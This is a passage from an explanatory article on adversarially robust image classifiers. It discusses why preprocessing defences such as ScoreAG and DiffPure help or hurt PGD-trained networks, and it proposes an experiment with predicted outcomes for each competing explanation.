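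The L-infinity networks gained little from ScoreAG, even though they had many errors left to correct. One of them drops from 92.4% accuracy on clean pictures to 81.4% on corrupted ones, and ScoreAG recovered just 0.2 of those 11 points. Internal denoising could explain the small gains if the remaining errors come mainly from damage such as fog and low contrast, which robust CIFAR-10 networks handle badly and which a denoiser may not remove. The published averages don't separate the corruptions, so they can't confirm this. Kollovieh and colleagues also set ScoreAG to stay closer to the input for the robust classifiers, with a guidance scale of 40 instead of their usual 10, which limits how much it can help or harm.

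If the network already removes the noise internally, denoising the input beforehand should make little difference. Internal denoising can therefore explain a lack of improvement, but not the large losses that Zhou and colleagues found. An attack on the denoiser explains those losses much better.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The contest and the resolution tests both use ImageNet-sized pictures, but neither applies compression, blur or a diffusion purifier to attacked pictures before a PGD-trained ImageNet model classifies them. An experiment could do this with standard and robust versions of the same architecture, perhaps for both ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt. Each network would classify the same validation photographs with and without preprocessing, in three conditions: clean, attacked through the network alone, and attacked through the preprocessing and the network together.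 Researchers would then retrain the networks on preprocessed pictures and repeat the tests. The attack used to retrain the robust networks would have to include the preprocessing, since otherwise retraining could weaken their robustness.

The explanations predict different results for the robust network:

| Explanation | Clean pictures | Attack on the network alone | Attack on both | After retraining |
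|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing removes needed detail | Accuracy falls | Rescues offset by losses | Accuracy falls | Most of the loss remains |
| Preprocessed pictures are unfamiliar | Accuracy falls | Rescues offset by losses | Accuracy falls | Most of the loss disappears |
| The network needs PGD noise | Little change | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Most of the loss disappears |
| The network already ignores the noise | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |
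| The attacker exploits the preprocessing | Little change | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls | Much of the loss disappears |

Researchers should compare the effect of preprocessing on the robust network with its effect on the standard network. If compression, for instance, reduces both networks' clean accuracy by the same proportion, the loss has nothing to do with adversarial training. Researchers should also report how many pictures become correctly classified after preprocessing and how many become misclassified, instead of only the net change. A net change of zero could mean that the preprocessing did nothing, or that it corrected 100 classifications and made 100 others wrong.

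A simpler test would check directly whether the network needs PGD noise. The researchers know the exact perturbation in each attacked image, so they can subtract a quarter of it, then half, then all of it, without blurring or compressing the image. If accuracy rises steadily as the perturbation shrinks, the network doesn't need the noise. If accuracy first falls and then recovers, the network may be tuned to perturbations of a particular size. Repeating the test with random noise of the same size would show whether any such effect is specific to PGD.

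Compression, blur and resizing are fast enough to test on all 50,000 validation images, but diffusion purifiers are too slow. Dou and colleagues report that DiffPure takes 81.5 seconds to process a batch of 32 ImageNet images on one GPU. Their attack uses 200 steps with 20 random runs per step, so it needs 4,000 such passes per batch. Attacking 512 images would take about 60 days on one GPU, not counting the time to compute gradients.
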